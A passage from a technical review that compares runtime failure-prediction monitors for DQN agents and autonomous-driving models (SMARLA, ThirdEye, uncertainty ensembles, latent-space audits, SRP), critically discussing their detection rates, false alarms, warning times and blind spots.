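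Zolfagharian and colleagues treat this as a range that contains the probability of a violation with 95% confidence, which is too strong a claim. With 400 trees and the same σ, the upper end would be 0.48 and there would be no alarm, even though the monitor would have learned from the same episodes. The interval is more useful as a margin that makes the alarm go off earlier.

### Early alarms in two tasks, late ones on the highway

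They tested the monitor on DQN agents in three simulations. In cartpole, a violation means the cart moves too far from the centre, not that the pole falls. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb the right-hand hill, and a violation means it crosses the left border. In the highway task, a violation is a collision with another car. They trained the forests on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes per task, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe. The table gives the results on 1,000 further episodes per task.

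| Task | Violations caught | False alarms | Average step of alarm | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 41 | 105 | 67 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 21 | 74 | 57 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In all three tasks, the monitor's accuracy levelled off when roughly half of the episode remained, and many alarms came even earlier. But half of a highway episode that ends in a crash is only a few steps. The highway monitor also missed 19 crashes and raised more false alarms than correct ones. The paper reports precision and recall of about 97% for this monitor, but these averages are weighted mostly toward safe episodes. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been correct in about 94% of the highway episodes.

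Failures in Cartpole and Mountain-Car are probably easier to predict mainly because the starting position determines whether the episode ends in a violation, not because the Q-values are more informative. In the standard versions, the physics involves no chance and the agents always take the action with the highest value, so the monitor only has to recognise the bad starts. On the highway, slower cars come into view partway through the episode, so the first observation doesn't show everything that could cause a violation.

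An engineer can reduce false alarms by waiting until the lower end of the interval passes 50%. In cartpole this removed all 11 false alarms, but alarms came about 16 steps later on average, and one came only 8 steps before the failure.

Every episode ran to its end even after an alarm, so the study measured how much time a fallback controller would have had but didn't test whether that was enough. It also didn't compare SMARLA with a monitor that reads the state. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that Q-values summarise the state more compactly, but a Mountain-Car state is two numbers, position and velocity, and the agent has three Q-values. A monitor that read those two numbers might have done as well.

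### Saliency maps as a warning

The monitors that use saliency maps come from research on self-driving cars. The driving models in that research learned by imitating a human driver's steering or route. They have no Q-values, so the results only suggest what a saliency monitor might do for a DQN.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a student network to predict the error in the steering angle of a driving model called PilotNet. The student's input was PilotNet's saliency map for each camera frame. They made the training maps with a weakly trained PilotNet because an accurate model makes too few mistakes to learn from.

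An error of more than five degrees counted as unsafe. At steering angles up to 30 degrees, a student trained on maps caught 42% of the unsafe errors, compared with 18% for one trained on the camera images. Between 30 and 60 degrees the figures were 56% and 51%, and above 60 degrees both students caught 68%.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these figures. A student that overestimates every error would catch more unsafe frames but also interrupt the driver more often, so the 42% may partly reflect overestimation. The student estimates the error in the current frame, which leaves almost no time to react.

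Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, aimed for a warning several seconds ahead, using a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It draws a map of each frame with SmoothGrad and calls the result an attention map. It then reduces the map to a single score, for which they tried three formulas:

- the average brightness of the map
- the average change since the previous map
- the error made by an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map and rebuilds it, after training on maps from normal driving

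The monitor takes the highest score in each window of about one second. It raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold chosen to give false alarms in 5% of normal windows.

In a driving simulator, bad weather, darkness and deliberately introduced training faults made the car leave the road 349 times. ThirdEye's change score caught 99% of these failures, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, an older monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera image, caught 86%. Only 44% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct, compared with 31% of SelfOracle's.

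A monitor like this can't detect a wrong cue that the model has always used. The gradient of the toy car's value for driving is (2, 1) in every state, so its average is always 1.5 and its change is always 0, even when the marker is about to mislead the car. The change score, as the paper defines it, can also miss a shift in influence from the road to the trees. It averages the signed differences between two maps, so the score is 0 if the total influence stays the same.

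### The same drives, scored by an ensemble

The most direct comparison of saliency with uncertainty is *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024). Two of them had worked on ThirdEye, and they reused its recorded drives, now with 265 failures. They scored each frame by how much the steering angles from an ensemble varied, and also tried dropout with 32 passes through one network. The table gives averages over warnings one to three seconds ahead. The F3 score combines the two columns before it and gives more weight to catching failures.

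| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| Dropout | 92% | 37% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66% |

The ensembles' main advantage over ThirdEye is that they raise fewer false alarms. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five caught only slightly more of the failures, 84% against ThirdEye's 82%. The small ensemble was also much faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per frame. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble because it has to compute a map for every frame.

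Grewal and colleagues used the threshold at which each monitor scored best, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The ensembles were also separate from the networks that drove the car. In the drives with a faulty model, the ensembles' disagreement showed how unfamiliar the scene was to sound networks, whereas Stocco and colleagues had drawn their maps from the faulty model itself. This difference may not matter to an engineer who wants a working monitor. The results strongly support choosing an ensemble over ThirdEye, but Grewal and colleagues didn't test whether adding the maps would improve an ensemble.

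### Maps of six cameras at once

Newer driving models plan a whole path from several cameras. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether saliency could predict which of these paths were dangerous. Their method hides regions of the six camera images and measures how far the planned path moves. It then summarises the resulting saliency map in three numbers: how evenly the saliency is spread over all the pixels, how widely it is spread within each image, and how unequally it is divided among the cameras. They expected a path that depends on one small area to be riskier.

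They used these numbers to predict whether the planned path would collide with obstacles in recorded drives, and the AUC was about 0.77 for each of three driving models. To check whether crowded streets explained this, they made the same prediction from the number and arrangement of visible objects, which gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.64. On scenes left out of the fitting, the AUC for the saliency numbers was still 0.76 to 0.78.

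This is good evidence that a map contains information about danger that a simple description of the scene lacks. However, each map took between 3 and 21 minutes to compute, so the method is not yet fast enough to give warnings while a car is moving. The main comparison also left out two obvious alternatives, an uncertainty estimate and the planned path itself.

### Internal signals against inputs and outputs

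A driving system's planned path is a strong alternative to its internal signals, the numbers its hidden layers compute on the way to an output, for predicting its errors. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained small networks to predict the errors of two systems: LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, and VAD, which plans a path. One monitor read internal signals. The other read only the finished lane map for LaneSegNet, and the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path for VAD. The table gives their AUCs.

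| Failure to predict | Internal signals | Inputs and outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet's lanes are over 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD's path is over 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD's path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD's path comes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

The last column shows what internal access adds, because the frames and labels stay the same and only the extra signals change. Those signals produced no statistically clear improvement in any of these tests. The 2-metre test is partly circular, since the planned path determines whether a failure occurred. The boundary and road-user tests are fairer, because the outside monitor never received the positions of the road edges or of other people.

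The result depends on giving the outside monitor all the information it could reasonably have. On a related test, which counted both large deviations and collisions, internal signals gave an AUC of 0.844. Outside information gave 0.753 when limited to the car's motion and the command, 0.815 when limited to the path and the command, and 0.900 when all of it was used. A comparison with only one of the two limited sets would have suggested that internal access helps.

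Despite the audit's results, the internal signals may still contain extra information, since VAD computes its path from them. A small network may learn more easily from the 24 outside numbers than from 512 internal ones. High AUCs can also overstate how well any of the monitors works. The driving command alone predicted large heading errors with an AUC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns. On sharp bends, where most of these errors happened, all the monitors were close to chance.

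Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, reported better results for internal signals in October. Their driving models, which included VAD, drove in a simulator where they could actually crash, run a red light or leave the route. SRP gives a risk score ℓ to each internal vector that describes a road user, the car itself or a piece of the road. It combines the n scores as

risk = log[ (1/n) · Σ exp(ℓ) ]

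If nine vectors score 0 and one scores 4, the plain average is 0.4, but this formula gives 1.85. One dangerous car in a scene full of harmless ones therefore affects the result more than it would in a plain average.

| Driving model | SRP, AUC | Path changes, AUC | Failures SRP caught | SRP's average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73% | 1.12 s |
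| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71% | 1.23 s |

The other monitor scores how abruptly the planned path and the controls change from moment to moment. Both monitors had to recognise frames from the last two seconds before a failure, so the longest warning that could count was two seconds. The average warning times count a missed failure as zero seconds. When SRP gave a warning, it came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure.

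Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds for these warnings on the test routes themselves, keeping false alarms to at most 5% of harmless frames. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the rival caught 60% of the failures on DriveTransformer with fewer false alarms than SRP, which caught 44%.

The comparison uses the same driving models, routes and labels throughout, but SRP, unlike the original rival, learned from labelled failures. After the rival's signals received similar training, SRP's warnings on DriveTransformer came only 0.014 seconds earlier on average. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't isolate the value of internal information, so the results don't contradict the audit. For a Q-network, the audit suggests using the state alongside the Q-values before trying methods that need access to the hidden layers.

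### What past failures leave out

SMARLA, SRP and the steering student all learn from recorded failures, so they may not recognise a new kind of failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that SMARLA, their monitor, "cannot learn from what we have not observed". It ignores any group of Q-values that never occurred in the training episodes. They considered stopping the agent when it reached such a group, but their test episodes contained few of them and the predictions were still accurate. In an unfamiliar environment, ignoring these groups could be dangerous, because the forest would have the least evidence when the risk was hardest to judge. Retraining the agent also changes its Q-values, so the monitor would then need new episodes.

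Even a familiar group can hide a failure. The toy car's Q-value for driving is 1.1 both at a distance of 0.5 with a marker reading of 0.6 and at a distance of 0.7 with a reading of 0.2. Its Q-value for braking is 0.6 in both cases, so the car drives in both, although it should brake at the shorter distance. A monitor that reads only Q-values can tell the two cases apart only if the earlier steps of the episode differed.

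Here a saliency map could in principle help distinguish the dangerous case from the safe one, because removing the marker lowers the value of driving by 0.6 in the dangerous case and by 0.2 in the safe one. But a monitor that read the distance and the marker directly would have the same information without a map.

None of these studies shows that adding saliency to Q-values or uncertainty improves failure prediction. Mohseni and colleagues couldn't compare their student model with an existing uncertainty method because the experiments behind that method were too limited. Grewal and colleagues found uncertainty better than saliency but didn't combine them, and Yang and colleagues combined saliency only with descriptions of the scene and the car's motion. To test this for a DQN, researchers could train one monitor on the state, the Q-values and an ensemble's disagreement, and another on the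 same inputs plus saliency. They could then compare how many failures each catches at the same false-alarm rate, including kinds of failure that neither saw in training.
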